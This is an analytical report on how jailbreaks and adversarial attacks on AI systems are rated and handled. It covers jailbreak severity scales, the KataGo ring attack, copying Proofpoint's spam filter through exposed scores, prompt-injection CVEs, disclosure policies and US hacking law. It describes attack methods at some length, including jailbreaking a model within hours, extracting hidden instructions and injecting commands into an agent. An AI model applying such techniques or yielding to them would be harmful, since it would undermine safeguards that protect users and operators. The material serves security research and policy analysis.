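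Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also causes more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. The change may have satisfied the government, but judging by Anthropic's own evidence, it can't have made attackers much less capable.

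Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. But CNAS notes, citing the model's own documentation, that the UK institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

### The draft severity scale

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Such a proof doesn't show how much work the next successful attack will take, which varies enormously in practice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the results of trying the same attacks on four leading models.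 The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in two of the models and none in the other two.

If some jailbreaks will always exist, developers and governments need a way to decide which ones are urgent. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak's level depends on four scores, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

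| Score | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker's existing tools can already do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or makes experts much faster, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | A working attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The first or second try works |
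| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | The technique is public |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, reviewers rate it CJS-0 and end the assessment. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no fix will be available soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

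When the scores are added, a well-known trick that helps attackers slightly can outrank a secret one that greatly helps experts, because its higher scores for ease and publicity make up for the smaller gain. Reviewers can correct this by raising the secret trick's level, but the ranking then depends on their judgement, and the scale was meant to make different people's judgements easier to compare.

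### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the CJS scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used logging library. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, and assumes that no other tool or model could have done so. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is severe. If a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, the capability gain and the CJS level are both zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

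This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but output that adds little can still do harm. A company that never updated its software is still exposed to Log4Shell, even if the attacker could have found the flaw without the jailbreak.

By the same rule, Anthropic's test results would put the Amazon finding at CJS-0, since weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. The company wrote the scale after the dispute, and its first step would have settled the dispute in the company's favour. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a good reason for someone outside the company to check which tools count as "widely available".

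The rule also makes one developer's score depend on other developers' safeguards. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak protection, attackers can get the same help there, so a jailbreak of the well-protected model adds little and its developer's score falls. Each developer could cite the others as a reason not to hurry, even though together they have made attacks easier. A regulator would need to look at the rival's model too.

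### Comparison with software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Both severity ratings for EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, were CVSS scores. The base score depends on features of the flaw itself, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly an attack would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability.

CVSS is a poor fit for jailbreaks. Under version 3.1, a flaw that doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability scores zero, however much harm the user later does elsewhere with the model's answer. The base score also stays the same when attackers acquire better tools. Log4Shell received a 10 in 2021 and still has it, whereas a jailbreak that rediscovers it has fallen to CJS-0. The scores differ because CVSS rates what an attacker can do to a server that has the flaw, while CJS rates how much the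 jailbreak helped the attacker.

Resilient Cyber welcomes the proposal but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. Organisations used base scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether outsiders can reach the affected machine. Other systems now fill some of these gaps. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

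CJS also omits the circumstances of deployment. The same jailbreak might make a customer-service chatbot embarrass its owner, or make an agent with access to a company's servers damage them. Microsoft's ratings for its own products depend on effects, so they handle this difference better. But Microsoft knows what its products can reach, while a developer who sells access to a general model often doesn't know what customers have connected to it. The developer can rate what the jailbreak unlocks, but the customer has to work out what that would mean in its own system. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip this step, based on their record with CVSS.

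Other proposals use different measures. CNAS, writing a few days before Anthropic published its four criteria, also asked whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long agent task. 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of AI flaws, scores jailbreaks out of 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The score gives 40% of its weight to how many vendors and models a technique affects, 30% to whether it works on other subjects and 30% to output quality. In 0DIN's example, a technique earns 1.5 points for affecting three of five vendors, 1.05 for affecting seven of ten models, 2 for working on two of three subjects and 2.4 for output of 80% quality, for a total of 6.95.

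Such a score is useful to a developer who wants to know how many products need fixing. It doesn't measure whether the attacker could have got the same result without a jailbreak, so a technique that extracts freely available information from every model could score very high.

### A successor from the industry's own forum

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework is strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. It keeps the draft's moving baseline and four criteria, under slightly different names, and scores each criterion from zero to three. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against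 relying on the framework before then.

Capability gain now sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This addresses the problem with adding scores, because publicity and ease of use should no longer push a nearly useless jailbreak up the ranking. The forum also changed the definition of the top score for capability gain, so a jailbreak now earns a three if the model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. Testers can measure this by comparing the jailbroken model with an unprotected copy, but usually only the developer has such a copy.

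Resilient Cyber argued in the summer that a scale owned by the companies it grades would lack credibility, and that objection still applies to the forum's version. It suggested OWASP, the software-security community, as the most natural owner, because OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before anyone decides on a response. In the Fable case, such an independent test could have checked within days whether the weaker models did as well as Anthropic claimed.

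## Game-playing and scoring systems beaten by legal moves

Some systems receive accurate inputs and still make decisions that an opponent can exploit. A Go program receives the exact position of every stone, and a lender's model receives the figures on the application form. An attacker who knows of a situation that the system handles badly only has to create it, and can sometimes do so without breaking a rule.

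### Training an opponent against a fixed player

A policy is the rule by which a program chooses its next action. To build an adversarial policy, the attacker takes a fixed copy of the program he wants to beat, called the victim, and trains an opponent against it by reinforcement learning: the opponent tries moves, and the training rewards it for winning. It can make only the moves that the game permits. Since the victim never changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the surroundings, so a game for two players becomes a problem for one. He looks for the policy with the highest average value of

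Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Here sₜ is the state of the game at step t, aₜ is the opponent's move, and sₜ₊₁ is the state after both players have acted. R is the reward, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The rules of the game replace the limit ε on changed pixels.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of attack on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up, after less than 3% as many training steps as the runner. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner, which could observe its position, made poor moves. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random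 won less than 1%, so an unusual opponent alone wasn't enough to confuse the runner.

### The ring attack on KataGo

Those robots were clumsy compared with people, and a much stronger player might not have had such a weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead to a depth measured in "visits" per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

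The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, which is called gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program in this way has the same access. When the attackers' adversary program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The researchers' first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass when KataGo wrongly evaluated itself as far ahead, which let the adversary end the game with more points under the computer rules in use. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost every game. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a different strategy. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, or about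 14% of KataGo's training compute. The table shows how the second adversary did against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be wrong by more than ten percentage points. They still show that deeper search is an impractical defence, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

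The adversary starts by building a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that such programs have trouble judging groups that form a closed loop. These groups are rare in normal games, so a program that learns by playing itself gets little practice with them.

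The adversary is a poor Go player. It gives away so much of the board that in one game KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% within ten moves. The adversary's plan works only if the opponent builds the ring and then ignores the danger, and someone who has played for a few months could see how to save the ring. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the adversary, and it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It had not trained against people, and it modelled them as if they were KataGo, although Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

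The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern as evidence of an attack, because an adversary that beat everyone would just be a better Go player.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have used the trick against several other leading Go programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

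If a day on one graphics processor cost $25, the training would have cost about $56,000. That is a high price for winning at Go, but only the first attacker has to pay it, because he can teach the method to others.

### Defences since 2022

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

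In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one of the two others, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional design caused its vulnerability. A vision transformer is a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network.

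| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
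| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the compute used to train its victim, but it was nearly useless at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 version dropped from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

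The results suggest that a network learns to recognise the rings it has trained on, but not rings in general. People see little difference between the rings and find them equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues think it might still be possible to train on enough attacks to cover them all, but in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

Another group mixed transformer layers with KataGo's usual type of layer. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that this greatly reduced the ring adversary's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. That is encouraging, but KataGo's first patch also worked against an existing adversary and failed against a retrained one. KataGo has since adopted transformers, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. The announcement says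 the new network misreads complicated fights less often, but gives no results against ring attacks. Strength alone is poor evidence of safety here, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also a strong player.

A different approach is to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. Tseng and colleagues recommended trying this, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in a fighting game. The programs trained this way were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained opponent still beat every one of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks. *GARIP* (2026) modifies self-play by using a running average as a reference point to stop the program from cycling through the same strategies. This made programs harder to exploit in Connect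 Four and Othello, but it only weakened their play in a very small board game where ordinary self-play didn't cycle.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that attacks can also come from neutral third parties who share an environment with the victim. One existing defence worked in a two-sided contest with a single attacker the defender knew about beforehand. An open system such as road traffic would rarely meet those conditions.

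### Applicants who move towards the threshold

Lenders also face opponents, most of whom are applicants who just want a loan. *Strategic Classification* (Moritz Hardt and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between a "Jury", which chooses a classifier, and a "Contestant", who sees the classifier and changes his features if the benefit exceeds the cost.

Suppose a loan is worth 100 to an applicant, and each extra point on his credit score costs him 4 in money and trouble. If his score starts at x and he raises it to x′, his gain is

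100 − 4 · (x′ − x)

if he gets the loan. He will therefore move up to 25 points. Suppose also that people with an original score of at least 600 will repay, and that the extra points don't make anyone a better risk. A lender who sets the threshold at 600 will attract people from 575 upwards. One who foresees this will set it at 625.

| Original score | Threshold of 600 | Threshold of 625 |
|---|---|---|
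| 580 | Spends 80 and gets the loan | Would have to spend 180, so doesn't apply |
| 610 | Gets the loan at no cost | Spends 60 and gets the loan |
| 630 | Gets the loan at no cost | Gets the loan at no cost |

The higher threshold gives the lender the right customers, but the applicant at 610 now has to spend 60 to look as reliable as she already was. If she doesn't know how to raise her score, or thinks it dishonest, she is turned down. The threshold also fails when applicants pay different amounts per point. Someone who pays 10 per point can raise his score by only 10 points, so at 610 he can't reach 625, while someone at 580 with a good adviser might pay 2 per point and reach it for 90. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) cites later papers on these unequal effects and the wider social cost.

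With one score and one price, the lender can simply add 25 points, but real applicants can change many things at different costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs it is NP-hard to find a rule close to the best one, even if the lender already knows who deserves a loan, so no known method reliably solves large cases in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even finding a locally best rule is intractable in general. A lender can still use a rule that works reasonably well, but shouldn't expect to calculate a perfect response to gaming.

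The model above assumes every change is gaming, which is unfair to many applicants. Suppose a score rises by 15 points when someone owes less on her credit card. One applicant pays off the debt from her wages and keeps it low, so she has become a better risk. Another borrows from his brother, clears the card the day before the lender checks, and runs the debt up again a week later. The balance he reported was true, but his risk hasn't changed. A third sends in a forged card statement that shows a lower balance than he has.

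The lender should want the first applicant's behaviour and can discourage the second's by using the average balance over a year. Averaging would not stop the forger, so the lender has to check the forger's statement with the bank. If the application form asks about private loans and the second applicant leaves out his brother's, he has made a false statement too. Whether an applicant is gaming the system or lying therefore depends partly on what the lender asks.

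### Attacks on financial records

Researchers have also applied attack methods developed for images to the rows of figures used in credit and fraud scoring. As with the feature lists of malware detectors, many changes produce a record that couldn't exist. *CaFA* (2025) argues that attacks that ignore this misrepresent how robust a model is in practice. It infers from the data the constraints that a realistic record must satisfy, and counts how many of its altered records satisfy them.

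*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) searches for small changes that fool the model while satisfying the rules of the domain. The search adds a penalty for each broken rule. For example, nobody can have more open accounts than accounts in total, so a record with 12 open accounts and 9 in total might get a penalty of 3, which the search has to bring down to zero.

An applicant may be unable to produce a record even if it satisfies every rule. He can ask for a smaller loan or a longer term, but he can't change his age, and he can't remove a missed payment from a credit agency's files without lying or breaking in. A useful test would let the attack change only the columns an applicant controls, and would account realistically for how hard each one is to change.

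*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tests models for peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to one another through a website. Its attacks include the fast gradient sign method and "salt-and-pepper" noise, a random corruption familiar from images. The researchers adjusted the strength of the attacks to cause "meaningful but plausible degradation" without making the models collapse. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but the damage partly reflects the strength they chose, so a lender can't use it to estimate how many bad loans a clever applicant could obtain.

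*FraudBench* (2026), a set of tests for fraud and credit-risk models, argues that researchers should test more than neural networks and measure more than accuracy. Many financial firms use collections of decision trees. The scores from these models change in steps, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow but can still search by trial and error. Accuracy is a poor measure because fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99.9% accurate.

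Fraud detection also differs from credit scoring in that the attacker is already impersonating someone before the model scores a payment. A thief with a stolen card might split a purchase of 900 into three of 300 because the model scores smaller payments as less suspicious. Splitting the purchase is evasion in the narrow sense, and every payment is valid in form. The thief is spoofing the cardholder's identity whether or not the model flags the payments.

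### A legal move against a bad policy

None of the STRIDE categories fits the ring attack. The attacker plays under his own name, places stones where the rules allow, and doesn't tamper with KataGo's code or the server. He wins the game, which every player is authorised to try to do. The applicant who clears his card for a week is in much the same position, provided he answers the lender's questions truthfully. He uses a rule the lender chose to get a loan the lender didn't mean to give him.

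A forged income statement is ordinary fraud. It would also deceive a human loan officer, and the lender can detect it by checking with the employer or the tax office. Calling it an adversarial example adds little, even if the forger used a gradient to decide what income to claim. That might make the lie less suspicious, but the same check would still expose it.

The ring attack and the cleared card could both be seen as quality defects that don't concern a security team. This is mostly right for KataGo, because a program that loses a friendly game has a bug, and its developers have been treating the ring attack as one. Similarly, if a lender's model misjudges a few unusual applicants who don't know about the error, the lender needs a better model.

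Engineers usually judge quality by average performance, but an opponent looks for unusual cases where the system fails. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, including by professionals, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody before them who had exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones. Tests on normal games would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

Suppose a lender's model wrongly approves one rare kind of applicant, who makes up 1 in 10,000 applications and costs the lender 5,000 each time. Over 100,000 applications, the lender makes 10 bad loans and loses 50,000, which it may reasonably ignore. If a broker discovers the pattern and coaches 1,000 clients to fit it, the lender loses 5 million. The model has not changed, but the frequency of its error now depends on an adversary.

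A weakness of this kind becomes a security problem when someone can search for it and exploit it repeatedly for profit at another person's expense. Trading programs are a clear example. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker can't alter other people's orders but can place his own, which appear in the program's input data. The attack can be profitable even if it rarely works, provided one success covers the cost of many attempts.

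The owner of such a system should test it against an opponent trained to beat it, as well as on past cases, and repeat the test after each fix. Every attack on KataGo described here relied on a victim that stayed the same while the attacker practised. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is still learning. A lender could more simply watch for a sudden increase in applications of a previously rare kind and have a person review them before any money goes out.

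## Whether a fooled model counts as a vulnerability or as hacking

How people classify an attack has practical consequences. A vendor that accepts that a fooled model is a vulnerability will usually repair the product and warn its customers, and it may pay the person who found the flaw. That person could go to prison if a prosecutor can call the same trick hacking.

### The exposed scores in Proofpoint's filter

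In 2019 two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, got past Proofpoint's e-mail filter by first building a copy of it. The filter added its spam scores to each message's headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs usually hide. An outsider could collect these scores by writing to addresses that didn't exist, since a customer's mail server might bounce the message with the headers still attached. With enough scored messages, the researchers could train their own model, use it to find what led to good scores, and write messages that the real filter would score favourably.

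An attacker learns far more from a filter's scores than from its verdicts. Suppose the filter scores a message by adding up the weights of the words in it, from a list of 1,000, plus a constant. Each score gives the attacker one equation, so 1,001 suitably varied messages are enough to solve for all the weights and the constant. If he learns only whether each message arrived, he gets at most one bit per message, and would need at least about 10,000 messages to work out 1,000 weights to ten bits each.

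The flaw became CVE-2019-20634 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public list of flaws in particular products. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), describes the whole attack, from collecting the scores to crafting the mail, so it doesn't settle whether the flaw was the exposed scores or the fallible model. NVD classed the weakness as "incorrect comparison", which suggests that the filter's classification of mail was at fault.

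Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) suggests that the vulnerability was the exposure of the scores. The company rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. That rating reflects the information the attacker gained, but no harm from his favourably scored spam. The remedies also concern the scores and leave the model unchanged. Proofpoint told customers to reject mail for invalid addresses before it could bounce, and said they could also remove the header.

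Proofpoint also disputed the attack's reach. It said the researchers had copied an interim score that did not block mail directly and came from an engine that looked only for spam. It added that most customers also used a newer engine that adapts to each recipient. These claims come from the company that sold the filter, but they are specific and plausible.

The exposed scores are the better candidate for the vulnerability because someone could fix them. Removing the header would stop the attack as NVD describes it. The filter would still make mistakes, and a spammer with his own mailbox behind the same product could still learn from which of his messages arrived.

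### A flaw in every classifier

CERT/CC, the coordination centre that had also assessed the Cylance bypass, published a much broader warning on 19 March 2020, eleven days before the Proofpoint entry appeared. Its note VU#425163 covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. The analysts wrote that an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always fool it, and they called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm".

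Formally, they claim that an attacker can get an input mislabelled with a change smaller than some arbitrary ε. This can't hold for every ε, because a network's scores change continuously, so an input that isn't exactly on a decision boundary keeps its label if the change is small enough. The claim is a fair summary of results for undefended networks at the sizes of change that researchers normally test.

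CERT/CC named no vendors and knew of no specific practical solution. A bank that read the note would learn that it was probably affected, but it would have no patch to install. CERT/CC recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but does not guarantee protection, along with other layers of defence.

In the usual vocabulary, CERT/CC had described a weakness. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as failing to check the length of an input, while a vulnerability is an exploitable instance of that mistake in a product. The research organisation MITRE maintains a list of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *CWE-1039* covers products that use machine learning to recognise things and don't properly handle inputs built to mislead the model. *CWE-1427* covers prompt injection in products that build prompts from outside data. In both entries, MITRE says the consequences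 depend on the surrounding system.

GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a 2025 flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login. An attacker at the computer could use adversarial changes to pass as someone else, so Microsoft called it a spoofing vulnerability. GCVE also lists an October 2026 flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. A logged-in user could insert content into an AI agent's instructions and have commands run as other users.

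| Entry | What it describes | Products named | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU#425163 | Classifiers trained by gradient descent | None | Train against attacks and add other defences |
| CWE-1039 | Recognition systems that mishandle crafted inputs | None | Follow general design advice |
| CVE-2025-26644 | Adversarial changes that pass a biometric login | Listed versions of Windows | Install a later build |
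| CWE-1427 | Prompts that mix outside data with instructions | None | Follow general design advice |
| CVE-2026-96893 | Content inserted into an agent's instructions | GitLab EE 19.1 to 19.4 | Install 19.2.8, 19.3.5 or 19.4.2 |

The boundary between the two weaknesses is unsettled. Under CWE-1039, MITRE gives a jailbroken chatbot as an example and calls this prompt injection. Under CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, MITRE warns that jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection may have other root causes. EchoLeak, the e-mail attack on Copilot, might therefore not belong under that entry.

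People also apply the CWE entries loosely. Cisco used CWE-1039 for a flaw that let crafted file-transfer traffic escape inspection. It attributed the flaw to one module of its detection engine and did not mention machine learning. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 flaws under CWE-1427. The newest, from November 2026, lets users extract an assistant's hidden instructions. Microsoft no longer considers this kind of extraction a vulnerability.

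### When a fooled model gets a CVE number

Many of the organisations that assign CVE numbers are vendors, which assign them to flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, require all assigning organisations to decide whether a product has a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They may not base this decision solely on the product's use of AI.

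Under the CVE Program's general rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the implementation has a specific flaw. This excludes most evasion of spam and malware filters. Cylance's scanner might still qualify, because text from one video game got so many malicious files past it. In Proofpoint's case, the specific flaw would be the header that exposed the model's scores. The program also treats conditions that depend on each other as one vulnerability, so an assigner could reasonably register the exposed scores and the fallible model together.

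Being fooled by a physical attack should not count as a vulnerability unless the product has a security feature or a supported claim of protection against such attacks. Fooling Windows Hello counts, because a biometric login exists to reject impostors. A car misreading a stickered sign probably doesn't, unless its maker has claimed that it can resist such stickers.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get CVE numbers. An attacker with unrestricted access can fool any model, so a CVE number for one model would identify a weakness that all models share. NVIDIA would assign the number to the application that failed to control access or detect the hostile input. It makes an exception for a model that someone deliberately poisoned in training, because users can identify the specific bad file.

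NVIDIA publishes models, so this answer serves its interests. But the CVE Program's own AI working group took a similar view while drafting guidance on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. It told the CVE Board that most problems arise in the applications (CVE Board, 2025).

Together, NVIDIA's argument and the CVE rule on detection would mean that an ordinary failure to detect an attack isn't a vulnerability in either the model or the application. NVIDIA blames the application for not catching the adversarial input, but no application can catch every such input, and the CVE Program doesn't normally count getting past imperfect detection as a vulnerability. This is tolerable for a spam filter, since people expect some spam to get through. But if an application unlocks a door whenever a model returns the right name, engineers can identify a design fault in the application, such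 as the lack of a second check, and fix it.

### Why retraining is not a patch

A patch for ordinary software changes particular lines of code. The vendor can show that the old attack no longer works, and customers can tell from the version number whether they have the fix. Retraining a model changes many weights at once, which also changes some answers unrelated to the attack. If retraining changes a filter's verdict on 0.1% of a million daily messages, 1,000 messages a day will go to a different folder, including some that the filter used to sort correctly.

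A model that blocks the old attack may also remain vulnerable to similar ones. KataGo's developers trained it against the ring attack, and a retrained attacker then beat it with a slightly different ring. The CVE rules let assigners treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability, so they could give the same model a new CVE number after every round of training. Version numbers also become less useful. NVD describes the affected Proofpoint product as everything "through 2019-09-08", but Proofpoint says it updates its spam rules every five minutes.

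Engineers can often patch the code around the model. In MITRE's example, a small program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two numbered weaknesses. An attacker enters a number followed by an instruction to write a pirate poem about parrots. The developer can stop this attack completely by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, since the program doesn't need free text. An e-mail assistant does need free text, so its developer can't add an equivalent check.

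Microsoft seems to have repaired Windows Hello in this way. According to its notes for the April 2025 update, face login now requires a colour camera to see a visible face. If that was the fix, attackers have to fool a second sensor, and users can no longer log in by face in the dark.

### What vendors accept from researchers

A researcher who finds a flaw first needs the company to accept the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, taken from lists by the market analyst Gartner. They found 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often the policies included or excluded some of these flaws.

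| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Adversarial examples appear only five times in the table, so their 80% inclusion rate is weak evidence about the industry. Across the whole table, which is more informative, vendors readily accept flaws that expose data or let someone exceed their permissions, but often reject flaws that only make the model produce objectionable output.

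Eight vendors excluded reports without a demonstrable impact, and seven excluded expected model behaviour. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI offered no rewards for model safety problems because it can't fix them directly, but it accepted reports of them through another channel. Anthropic, which later drafted the jailbreak severity scale, ran a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks.

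Piao and colleagues describe two positions behind these policies. On one view, only the violated security property matters. A company should fix a leak of customers' data whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection, and its existing policy already covers both. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy but still patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. On this view, AI vendors face new expectations about preventing harm, whereas makers of spell-checkers were never expected to stop people from using their products to write abuse.

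The other view is that AI flaws need their own rules. Some vendors already route reports of them to separate addresses or rate them on separate scales. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers receive the ordinary reports and data scientists receive the AI ones. A data scientist may have no fix to offer except retraining the model.

The first position works well for deciding which reports to accept, since it doesn't require anyone to define an "AI flaw". It helps less with repairs, because a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model can restrict the assistant's tools but can't retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers whose model they use.

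Researchers also need to know whether testing could get them into legal trouble. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% include some form of safe harbour, which offers legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. Only 18% of the other policies do.

### Laws written for break-ins

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo and colleagues asked how the law should treat these attacks. Three of them had worked on the stop sign stickers. They used the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which largely punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. They imagined offenders who don't log in to anything, such as someone who hides commands for voice assistants in an advertisement's audio, someone who alters stop signs to make a competitor's driverless cars crash, and a shoplifter whose make-up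 makes a camera recognise another person.

Another part of the Act applies, regardless of access, to a person who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage to include any impairment of the integrity of data or a system. Aiming a laser at a lidar fits this fairly well, and so does hiding a command in a song. To apply it to the stop sign, a court would have to accept that a sticker transmits information to a car. By the same reasoning, make-up would transmit information to a camera, and a protester who wore it to hide from face recognition might be committing a federal crime.

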